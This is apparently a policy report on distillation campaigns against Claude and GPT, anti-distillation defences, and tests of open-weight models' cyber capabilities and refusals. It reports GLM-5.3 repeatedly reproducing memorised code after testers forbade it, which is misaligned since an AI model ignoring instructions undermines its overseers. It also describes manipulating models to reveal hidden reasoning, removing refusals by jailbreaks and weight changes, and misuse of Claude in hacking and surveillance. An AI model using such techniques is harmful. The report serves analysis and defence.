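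The last of the September reports, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, concerned a smaller operation. OpenAI hides its models' full reasoning from users, and the operators manipulated the models into revealing it. They did not break the company's encryption or get into its databases. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI noticed a little of this activity on 1 July, then saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. By 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the campaign, there were 15,000 users. At an average of four prompts per user over the two days, no single account would have attracted attention. OpenAI said that people working for Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of the activity, but that it was unclear whether all of it was connected.

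### The evidence for who was responsible

Anthropic said in February that it had identified the companies with high confidence from IP addresses, request metadata, the computer systems behind the requests and, in some cases, observations by other firms. It said it had traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched details in the Moonshot requests to the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it compared the timing of the campaign with the company's published product plans. These claims are specific enough to check against the records, but Anthropic has not made those public. It said it was sharing technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities, who could notice errors in its account.

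The September report contains details that an internet address could not reveal, such as which versions of Alibaba's Qwen model the data helped to train and why Zhipu's staff switched teacher models. Anthropic may have learned some of this from the requests, since several of the companies used Claude to assist with their own research and SenseTime had it write its distillation software. If so, the requests would be better evidence of the copiers' purpose than technical traces of who was connected to whom.

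Shared resellers make it harder to divide the totals between companies. Anthropic found that some accounts in Alibaba's second group also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Counting by account could therefore assign one company's traffic to another, even if Anthropic is right that both were distilling.

OpenAI published no technical evidence for its accusation against Moonshot and told CyberScoop that it was withholding further information for security reasons. The accusation has some support from Anthropic, which reported that Moonshot had been extracting Claude's hidden reasoning that same summer. But the two companies share information about such attacks, so their findings may not be fully independent.

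Both also have something to gain, since they compete with the companies they accuse. Anthropic used its February report to argue for export controls on advanced chips, a policy it already supported. AI CERTs, a certification company, reported that critics suspected Anthropic of seeking political leverage while it faced lawsuits over its own copying of data. It added that no independent investigator had verified Anthropic's evidence, and that legitimate large-scale testing of a model can resemble some of the patterns Anthropic flagged. That last objection is reasonable for a few thousand repetitive requests, but much less convincing for millions of requests sent through false identities to obtain reasoning that the developer had hidden.

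### Dates that do not fit

The government's advisory has a more basic problem with its dates. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were released after that period.

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of September, came out too late to supply training data for the original V3 or R1, and after the period the agencies gave. Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1, Grok 4 and the Gemini 2.5 previews also came out too late for the original R1. Only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps a model the agencies call "GPT-4 Mini" were available in time.

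The agencies could be right that DeepSeek distilled every model they named but wrong about when it did so and for which student models. DeepSeek kept the names R1 and V3 for updated models, including a new R1 in May 2025 and several versions of V3 later that year. A late version of V3 could have learned from GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agencies may have combined the results of several investigations into one list and put the wrong dates on it.

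The mistake matters because R1 first persuaded many people that a Chinese company could come close to the American leaders at low cost. The agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the value of distilled data. That figure comes from the technical report on the original V3, so it could only have left out the value of data from models that existed in 2024, which makes most of the agencies' list irrelevant to their claim about cost.

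The agencies' claim that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of Fable 5 data is hard to reconcile with the report Anthropic published two days later. Anthropic wrote that only one of its distillation cases involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class, and the only such case it describes is Zhipu's abandoned attempt. The claim is still possible, since Fable 5 came out in June and Kimi K3 was available by August. Anthropic may have left something out, or the agencies may have had evidence from other sources. The agencies' list of models that Moonshot distilled also includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone can download and distill without a false identity.

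The advisory does not separately confirm which models were distilled from which, because the agencies gave no evidence for their lists and at least one list cannot be right as written. These problems don't undermine Anthropic's or OpenAI's own observations, which don't rely on the advisory.

### Replies from China and the legal dispute

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the American allegations on 9 September. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the ministry said they lacked factual and legal grounds and called distillation a neutral and widely used technique. Anthropic and the US agencies agree that distillation is generally legitimate, but the ministry's point does not address the false identities, stolen payment cards and stolen access keys that Anthropic describes.

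DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly to the February accusations when AI CERTs wrote about them, and Johnson was still waiting for Moonshot's comment when his article appeared. Their silence is not an admission, since they might be following legal advice or see no benefit in a public argument, but it leaves outsiders with only the accusers' account of the traffic.

LawAI, which studies law and AI, thinks the ministry is partly right about the law. It considers a claim for theft of trade secrets very unlikely to succeed under current American law. Distillation often breaks a service's terms of use, but calling every such breach theft would make the word cover almost anything. Using false identities or misrepresented credentials to get around access limits is more serious and could support a claim of computer fraud. The law would therefore mainly punish how a company gained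 access to the model. A company that bought transcripts from a reseller might end up with the same student model and be harder to sue.

### Why counts of exchanges do not measure ability

Sokhansanj argued in July 2026 that distillation's contribution to Chinese models is unproven. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, written after Anthropic's February report, likewise treats the size of the benefit as the central question. The later reports gave far larger counts, but these don't measure how much the models benefited.

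Many of the exchanges were not training examples. Moonshot forwarded requests to Claude to serve its customers and saved at least some of the results, but Anthropic does not say how many. Zhipu had more than 3 million exchanges over ten days in June and used most of them to clean up material it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its own research systems. That may have improved its models a good deal, but through ordinary engineering rather than distillation.

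Exchanges also vary in value. OpenAI's 16,000 prompts over two days are about a ten-thousandth of Alibaba's total, but they were aimed at extracting the hidden reasoning that copiers want most. Large totals probably also include much repetition. Alibaba's is almost 190 times the number of examples DeepSeek used to distill its own R1. But the counts leave out any transcripts companies bought from others.

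Even perfect records of the training data would not settle how much distillation contributed, because the accused companies have skilled researchers and other ways to improve a model. Let S₀ be a model's score before distillation and S₁ its score afterwards, and let S′ be the score the company would have reached in the same time, with the same chips, by other means. The visible improvement is S₁ − S₀, but the contribution of distillation is

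S₁ − S′.

If a model's score rises from 50 to 70 points but would have reached 65 without distillation, distillation contributed 5 points, not 20. Nobody outside the company can observe that counterfactual score, and the company may not know it either.

The US agencies skipped this step. They concluded from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' development. Scale and sophistication are evidence of effort, and companies that pay resellers, rebuild their networks after every ban and risk a public scandal presumably think the data is useful. But a company might go to that trouble to save two months as readily as to gain a skill it could never have developed alone.

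The American companies' own experiments provide more direct evidence. Anthropic says it obtained significant improvements in coding, reasoning and agentic tasks with fewer exchanges than the copiers harvested. It also says a distilled model can gain dangerous biological or cyberattack skills even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects, because better general reasoning helps with nearly everything. Its threat report gives no figures for this effect, but if the claim is right, a developer cannot make distillation safe just by blocking dangerous topics.

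The size of the contribution therefore remains unproven, as Sokhansanj argues, but it is not necessarily small. Even a modest contribution may matter for misuse. If those 5 points would otherwise have taken the company six months, and the student's weights are public, anyone can have the ability six months sooner and defenders have six months less to prepare.

### What the new defences achieve

In October Anthropic described defences that it says cut the number of reasoning tokens distillers extracted by around 90 to 99 percent, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillers can still train on Claude's final answers and on the summaries of its reasoning.

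*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic trained one student model on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summarised reasoning. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software faults, the first student scored 80.4 percent and the second 71.8 percent. The student trained on summaries scored 8.6 points lower, but it is still a capable programmer. Without its score before training, nobody can calculate how much of that capability came from Claude.

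许 describes three layers of defence. First, Anthropic limits who can reuse Claude's stored reasoning and, for API accounts opened after 31 August, what customers can change in the conversation leading up to it. Second, classifiers look for attempts to extract the reasoning and block them. Third, Anthropic tightens usage limits on accounts that keep trying, and since 24 September it has charged for blocked requests wherever the safeguard's false-positive rate is below 0.1 percent. It has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of starting an attack.

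A false-positive rate under 0.1 percent means the classifiers wrongly block fewer than one in a thousand legitimate requests. Even at this low rate, many of the blocked requests could be legitimate if distillation is rare. For example, if one request in a thousand came from a distiller and the classifiers caught 95 percent of those, then out of a million requests they would block 950 from distillers and up to 999 from other customers. Up to about half of the blocked requests would then be legitimate, and Anthropic would charge those customers for answers they never received. Some developers have also had to rewrite software that relied on editing past conversations.

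Anthropic also says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic and given up meaningful revenue, and it concedes that doing nothing would be easier because distillers are paying customers. This gives the claim some credibility, since a company gains little from refusing good customers. The lost revenue also helps explain why a competitor might choose weaker defences. Anthropic warns that distillers can move to a less protected model, as Zhipu did.

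OpenAI reported similar progress on 20 November in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. In the company's own tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra (O'Shei, 2026, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*). OpenAI also trained student models on security tasks and found that they learned more from exact reasoning than from summaries, even after some reinforcement learning. According to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), the company has been banning thousands to tens of thousands of linked accounts a week.

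If every attempt succeeded or failed independently, collecting 10,000 pieces of hidden reasoning would take a copier about 18,500 attempts at the old success rate and 5 million at the new one. Each failure also gives the company another chance to notice the copying.

But attempts are not independent, because a copier can repeat whatever works. Anthropic's threat report describes a company that sent more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique. Most failed, and the company then used the successful ones in a larger attack. If 0.2 percent of 12,000 techniques worked, the copier would have 24 to choose from. Both companies' figures measure how well the defences work against attacks they know about, and Anthropic calls its own evidence early. Distillers had little time to adapt before October, and both sides of Anthropic's comparison omit the answers collected by any campaign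 it has failed to recognise. Answers collected before the defences were introduced are also still as useful for training as before.

Hiding the reasoning also has a safety drawback. O'Shei argues that people who run AI agents need to see the reasoning because it often gives the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions. Without it, a faulty agent may run for longer before anyone stops it. A developer that keeps the full reasoning can still monitor it, but customers cannot, even when an agent is about to delete their files.

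### Copiers with commercial aims

The only copiers these reports name are companies that sell AI models or services. None of the reports identifies a terrorist group or criminal gang that trained its own model on outputs from Claude or GPT. The criminals in Anthropic's threat report used Claude itself, sometimes with stolen access keys. Criminals have little reason to copy a model themselves when they can download a copied one for free.

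Developers therefore cannot expect to recognise copiers by harmful requests. In most of the campaigns, the copiers asked for help with programming, data analysis and long tasks, as legitimate customers do. Classifiers that look for weapons or malware would have passed nearly all of these requests. Zhipu's hacking puzzles are the exception, but even those resembled the exercises that security students use.

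A company's motives also affect what happens to the copy. DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai all publish weights, largely to win users, so an ordinary business decision can give criminals access to a copied ability. Outsiders can influence that decision in ways they can't influence a criminal's, because a company has customers, a reputation and a need for chips. It may agree to test a model or delay its release, as Z.ai did for two weeks with GLM-5.3. A copy can also do harm without being published. Anthropic warned in February that foreign companies could pass distilled abilities to military and intelligence services. The misuser would then be a state, and the public might never see the model.

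The absence of criminals from these reports is limited evidence that they aren't running distillation campaigns, because the companies found campaigns mainly by their size and repetition. Someone who wanted to copy one narrow skill might need only 10,000 transcripts, about 0.3% of Alibaba's traffic on its busiest day. Misuse classifiers might block the requests if the skill were openly dangerous, but the developer would have little chance of noticing if it were ordinary programming.

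## Outside tests of how capable and how guarded open models are

An open-weight model's usefulness to a misuser depends on what it can do and how often it refuses, whether or not its makers copied a closed model. Government institutes and private companies tested both in 2026. They mainly tested cyberattack skills and Chinese models, which led among open models.

### Measuring the lag

To measure the lag, testers give the same tasks to an open model and a series of older closed models. They find the closed model that did about equally well, then count the months between the two releases. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government body, did this in July 2026 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test.

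One test consists of 70 short tasks in fields such as cryptography and finding software flaws. The institute rates 18 of them as suitable for people with a technical background but little security experience, and 8 as work for people with more than ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at every task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older.

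The other test uses simulated company networks, in which a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. The main network, "The Last Ones", has about 20 computers and an attack path of 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. On average, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older.

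The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, combines the results of many tests into one scale and uses it to estimate the lag. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports a longer lag in general ability than in cyber skills.

| Open model | Test | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
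| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, combined cyber scale | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, combined general scale | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | UK AISI, short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | UK AISI, simulated networks | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

UK AISI summarizes its results as a lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The summary slightly understates the lag for DeepSeek's model, which was longer than 7 months on the simulated networks. The lag has probably shortened, but the two ranges overlap, the new one is based on two models, and the institute has not published the 2025 results in detail.

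The open models were also cheaper to run, so an attacker can afford more attempts with them. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 on short tasks that both always solved.

UK AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has only a few such networks. When a model stalls, the testers can't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long task. The networks also have no defenders, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms, so success there doesn't mean a model could break into a well-defended company. The tests probably understate the danger slightly in one respect, because the institute made no special effort to get the best performance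 out of the open models.

### A short lag can hide a large gap

CAISI's scale comes from item response theory, a method that examiners developed for comparing students who have sat papers of different difficulty. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ)).

CAISI fits these numbers to all its results at once, then scales them so that a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model solves a task half the time (odds of 1 to 1), a model 400 points above it would solve the task 91 percent of the time (odds of 10 to 1).

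The method lets CAISI compare models that did not all take the same tests. But it gives each model a single ability score, so it can't show that a model is excellent at finding flaws and mediocre at exploiting them. The lag CAISI calculates from these scores also doesn't measure how fast the best models have been improving. GLM-5.2 was only four months behind in cyber skills, but Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced two months before GLM-5.2 came out, was far ahead of it.

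The difference shows most clearly on ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University. It contains 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model tries to build an exploit, a program that turns the flaw into a working attack, and earns partial credit for each stage it reaches. In CAISI's evaluation, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent, compared with 57.2 for Mythos Preview, 40.7 for GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Claude Opus 4.8. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) had described GLM-5.2's abilities as an agent as rivalling those of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

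An open model can look closer to a leading closed model on a test its makers could have seen than on a private one. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 percent and Mythos Preview 92.9 on GPQA Diamond, a public set of hard science questions. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI wrote and keeps private, they scored 41.7 and 80.1. Public questions can end up in training data, and GPQA is also too easy for current models to show much of a gap. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found that it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own software test.

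Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 took the lead among open models in July, and Moonshot planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* came out on 23 July and was updated in August. The two institutes gave Kimi K3 32 percent on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 24 percent. CAISI had earlier given GLM-5.2 21.4 percent, so scores can move by a few points between reports. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The most capable closed models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

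On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. But it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, and it could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 percent to over 40 percent. If the true rate were 10 percent, 22 independent attempts would give about a 90 percent chance of at least one success, provided nobody noticed the failures. At GLM-5.2's price of $46 a run, those attempts would cost around $1,000.

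### What the models refuse

In these tests, refusals rarely prevented the models from doing offensive work. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 30 requests that openly stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, and the model refused most of them, even when the testers used publicly known jailbreaks. It refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI gave it. These results are compatible because the tasks mentioned no harmful aim, and building exploits is also routine work for people who test their employers' systems. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or simulated attacks either.

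In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. CAISI was testing the models' willingness to answer and did not check whether the answers were correct, so wrong instructions counted against a model as much as right ones. None of the assessments by CAISI or UK AISI measured how much an open model could help someone make a biological weapon, and UK AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its cyber results.

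CAISI tested the refusals that Z.ai had trained into GLM-5.2 but did not try to remove them, so its results are a minimum estimate of how easily someone could misuse the model. Anthropic did try to get past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, and Fasano and colleagues reported success rates of 64 to 100 percent. According to *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), a blog post by an advocate of running models on one's own computers, Anthropic tried three techniques 50 times each, and they worked 64, 92 and 100 percent of the time. Two of the techniques require more control over the model than users of Claude's API have. Claude refused when Anthropic tried the third on it.

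Changing the weights themselves was the technique that always worked, and it cost Anthropic about $4,400 in computing. GLM-5.3 refused more than 90 percent of clearly harmful requests before the change and between 2 and 12 percent afterwards, and it did no worse on science questions. Other people had put modified versions online within days of the model's release.

When CAISI and UK AISI compared abilities, they tested the American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, and the public cannot get those versions. Given the refusal rates above, someone who can't get past the safeguards on Claude or GPT may find that the best open model is the most capable one available for an attack, even though it is four months behind by the testers' measure.

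### Why testers disagree about GLM-5.3

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, and Anthropic published its own on 29 September. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, but judged it clearly weaker than the best American models and about four months behind them. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits almost as often as Mythos Preview did.

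The difference in dates explains most of the disagreement. Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with a model from April, whereas CAISI compared it with the best models available in September. An open model that comes out in August and matches a closed model from April is about four months behind, which is what CAISI reported.

The ExploitBench scores still look hard to reconcile, because each tester counted something different.

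| Tester | What it counted | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Complete exploits as a share of all attempts | 50 of 410 (12%) | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 (14%) |
| CAISI | Best of three attempts at each task, with partial credit | 61.1% | Best American model: 100% |
| Z.ai | Partial credit, pooled over three sets of results | 54.4% | GLM-5.2: less than half as much |

Taking the best of several attempts raises scores considerably. With three independent attempts, a model's chance of reaching a given stage at least once rises from 30 to 66 percent, or from 80 to 99 percent. A very good model can therefore score close to 100 percent under CAISI's rules while still failing individual attempts fairly often.

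Software settings also affect scores. According to its model card, Z.ai ran GLM-5.3 inside Claude Code, Anthropic's program for coding agents, and limited which websites the model could reach. CAISI had used its own version of the benchmark in its July assessment. Such differences may explain why CAISI gave GLM-5.3 a higher score than Z.ai did, even though Z.ai's way of pooling results is, if anything, more generous.

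Anthropic's result is good evidence that GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview are in the same range on this test, but not that either is better, because a difference of 6 successes in 410 attempts could easily be due to chance. The total also doesn't show how many different flaws each model could exploit, since a model might succeed repeatedly on a few easy ones. In a second test, with 100 tasks from other open-source projects, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4 percent and Mythos Preview in 6 percent. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had scored zero. Vonk reports that Anthropic took this as a sign that GLM-5.3 had crossed a threshold.

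CAISI found a much wider gap on a different test, ExploitGym, where GLM-5.3 scored 9.4 percent and the best American model scored 44.4 percent. Depending on the benchmark, GLM-5.3 can look more than half as good as the leader or about a fifth as good.

Open models also seem to fall further behind on longer attacks. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 scenarios, each an attack with several dependent stages. The model refused none and completed three at least once. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that this was Irregular's strongest result for any open-weight model. Irregular had seen similar progress in closed models starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, eight months before GLM-5.3 appeared, though it did not present this gap as a measure of lag. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests,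 researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026) also notes that GLM-5.3 still trails the leading models.

Irregular also found that models' memory of code from training affects many of these tests. It planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80 percent of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code, which it could compare with the altered version. The rules allowed this, but the model wouldn't have the same advantage with a company's private software. Closed models also use remembered code, so it may raise all models' scores without much changing how far open models lag behind closed ones. In other tests, Irregular forbade GLM-5.3 to reproduce code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so.

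The testers' interests help explain what they emphasised. Anthropic sells a closed model, competes with Z.ai and has asked governments to test GLM-5.3's successors, so it benefits if people regard powerful open models as dangerous. Z.ai benefits if customers believe that it has nearly caught up. Both companies therefore have reason to describe the gap as small. CAISI belongs to a government that wants American companies to stay ahead, and its summary stressed the remaining gap. These interests don't make the numbers wrong, and at least one of Z.ai's claims has outside support. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

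### Z.ai's two-week delay and the benefits to defenders

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and set aside the two weeks before the weights' release to test the model and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Its security partners could use the model only in controlled environments. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense* describes a "trusted access" programme that initially limited the most sensitive functions to these partners and to verified users.

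*China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly cited safety as a reason for delaying an open release. Concordia AI has ties to Z.ai, as the two later wrote a risk framework together, but the delay shows that a company can give defenders some notice and still publish weights. The article also lists three protections that Z.ai added: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training the model to reject malicious tasks.

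Training was the only safeguard released with the weights, and Anthropic's tests showed that it did little on its own. Z.ai can therefore truthfully say that it worked on safeguards for two weeks, even though Anthropic can reasonably say that the model came without meaningful ones.

OpenAI and Anthropic also restrict access to their most capable models for security work, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that their restrictions are permanent, unlike Z.ai's temporary one. Z.ai's two-week restriction adds little to a lag of about four months. Two weeks gives a software maker time to repair an urgent flaw, but many organisations take longer than that to install the repair.

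Before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it worked with two universities and several Chinese security companies, including Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, to find software flaws with the model. They found 2,436 confirmed flaws in 269 projects, more than 1,000 of them of medium or high severity, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). Partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 flaws with Mythos Preview. Neither model's weights were public when defenders used it, so the results show that such models are useful for defence but not that publishing the weights is necessary.

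Open weights offer defenders some things that a closed service can't. A bank can run an open model on its own machines, which keeps its source code and security logs in-house, and can adapt the model to its own systems. It doesn't have to worry that the provider will change or withdraw the model. Nor does it need permission, which matters to organisations that Anthropic or OpenAI would refuse or take months to approve. Smaller organisations without data-centre hardware can instead use a hosted service such as OpenVuln, which Z.ai launched alongside GLM-5.3 to scan code for flaws, as *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports.

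An organisation that hosts the model also takes on the provider's safety work. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* lists access controls, logging, monitoring and adversarial testing among the duties. A large bank may manage these well, but a small company might give the model access to its internal systems and monitor it less closely than Anthropic or OpenAI would. That is risky with a model that did not follow Irregular's instructions.

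### Similar ability does not prove copying

A lag of four months shows how soon an open model reached a score similar to a closed model's, but not how its makers achieved it. Z.ai says it trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws through practice on cyber tasks in controlled environments, which is an ordinary use of reinforcement learning. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, with about 700 billion parameters. Z.ai therefore achieved most or all of the improvement through further training in about two months.

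That training could have included another model's answers, as Anthropic says it did, but practice alone might produce the same scores. The change in the lag since 2025 could also have come from Chinese companies copying more, learning more from published research, or concentrating on programming and security because customers pay for them.

Whether an open model's capabilities were copied makes little difference to a hospital preparing for attacks, which has about the same time to repair its systems either way, but it matters a great deal to a developer deciding how much to spend on preventing distillation. Perfect defences against distillation would give defenders eight more months if they lengthened the lag from four months to twelve, but only one more month if they lengthened it to five.

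## Recorded misuse of models without safeguards

Tests can show what an open model could do for an attacker, but not whether anyone has used it that way. For example, Fasano and colleagues relied on simulated attacks when they judged that GLM-5.3 significantly increases the cyber abilities available to malicious actors. Evidence of real misuse is strongest for abuse imagery and much weaker for fraud and hacking. The long case studies that Anthropic published in September 2026 mostly concern people who misused its own models, which have safeguards.

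### Cases involving open or local models

A few cases from 2025 and 2026 involve open models, or models that the misuser ran on private computers.

| Harm | Actor | Model | What the evidence establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic child sexual abuse imagery | Many unnamed offenders | Modified open image models | That these are the most common tools for the purpose |
| Hacking and other malicious tasks | Unnamed | Open text models retrained for such tasks | That the models exist, but not what damage they did |
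| Mass surveillance in Mali | State intelligence service and a consultant | Unnamed model on local computers | How the system works, but not what happened to the people it profiled |
| Software for attacking air defences | Defence researcher in China | Self-hosted model, used alongside Claude | That the software was connected to the model, but not what the model contributed |
| Military use in China | Unnamed | Meta's open models | Only an allegation |

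The first two entries come from Casper and colleagues, who summarise other people's research. Their sources on abuse imagery include the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that traces such material online. Image generators can run on a home computer and don't involve copying Claude or GPT. They are still a useful precedent because closed services try to block these requests, open models are good enough for the purpose, and offenders mostly use the open models.

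There is less evidence about which models criminals use for other crimes. Bengio and colleagues consider it well documented that people misuse AI for scams, fraud, blackmail and intimate images made without consent, but they found little systematic data on how common or severe these harms are. Their finding covers AI in general, not specifically models without safeguards.

Criminal sellers are also unreliable sources on which models their products use. Anthropic found a group that sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model and stole their login details. A service that claims to run on a specially built criminal model could also be running on something else.

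The Mali case is the most detailed. A consultant, probably based in Bamako, used Claude to build a platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. A language model running on local computers writes a dossier on any phone number the intelligence service enters, and the consultant had removed the step that required a warrant. Anthropic's ban on the consultant stopped the design work, but the platform kept running. Anthropic does not say whether anyone had altered the local model, but no outside company can monitor its use or switch it off.

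The researcher in China used Claude to write software that ranks radars and missile sites in the order they should be suppressed, and at one point set the software's default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) uses the allegation about Meta's models as an example of how little a licence can do, because Meta's terms explicitly prohibited military use.

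### Models published with their refusals removed

Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in the newsletter *Transformer* that one large hosting platform offered more than 6,500 models labelled as having their safeguards removed in July 2026. A year earlier, Özcan and colleagues had put the number of text-generation models on the same platform at more than 200,000. If that number has not fallen, the models with such labels make up at most about 3 percent of the total.

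The count is a rough measure of supply. It misses models that nobody labelled and models on other sites, and it may include many versions of the same original. It also doesn't measure how many people use these models or what they use them for. The developer of one tool for removing refusals told Stokel-Walker that the result is simply a model that answers, and that people don't necessarily use it to do harm. Security researchers, novelists and people who dislike being lectured all have reasons to want one.

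Stokel-Walker found several models advertised for offensive hacking, including one whose makers say they tested it by having it write working ransomware. The platform's rules prohibit models designed for gaining unauthorised access or writing malicious code, but removing a model's refusals does not by itself violate those rules. In early October the platform took down a version of GLM-5.3 marketed for cyberattacks. A closely related model from the same uploader stayed up, and the uploader claims it refuses only 7.5 percent of harmful requests.

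Alan Woodward, a computer security expert at the University of Surrey, argues that mass distribution of models without safeguards makes a difference even though determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves. Ready-made versions matter most to people who lack the skill or patience to do that. Nobody has published an estimate of how many of these people commit crimes with them, and it could not be worked out from download counts.

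### What people did with guarded Claude models

Anthropic's September report covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. All of it involved Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, except one distillation case involving the more heavily guarded Fable or Mythos class.

A French-speaking hacktivist targeted 42 organisations, including European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, and got into at least 14 of them. The hacktivist combined the stolen data with older leaks and published a service that let anyone search by name for people linked to a political movement. An espionage operator that Anthropic connects to Russia targeted more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology company and demanded a ransom.

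In the fraud case, a Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April, these characters talked to at least 25,000 users, who paid to keep chatting. The report also describes nine influence operations, most of which attracted little or no real audience.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, from November 2025, describes an earlier case, which the company believes was the first large cyberattack to run mostly without human intervention. People chose the targets, and the AI found weaknesses in them and broke in.

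The harm in these cases is as serious as any on record for open models. The evidence is far more detailed because Anthropic could read the requests, follow an operation from one session to the next and sometimes identify the person behind it. However, the cases all come from one company, which says it chose the most notable and novel ones, so they don't show what typical misuse looks like.

### Weapons that could kill many people

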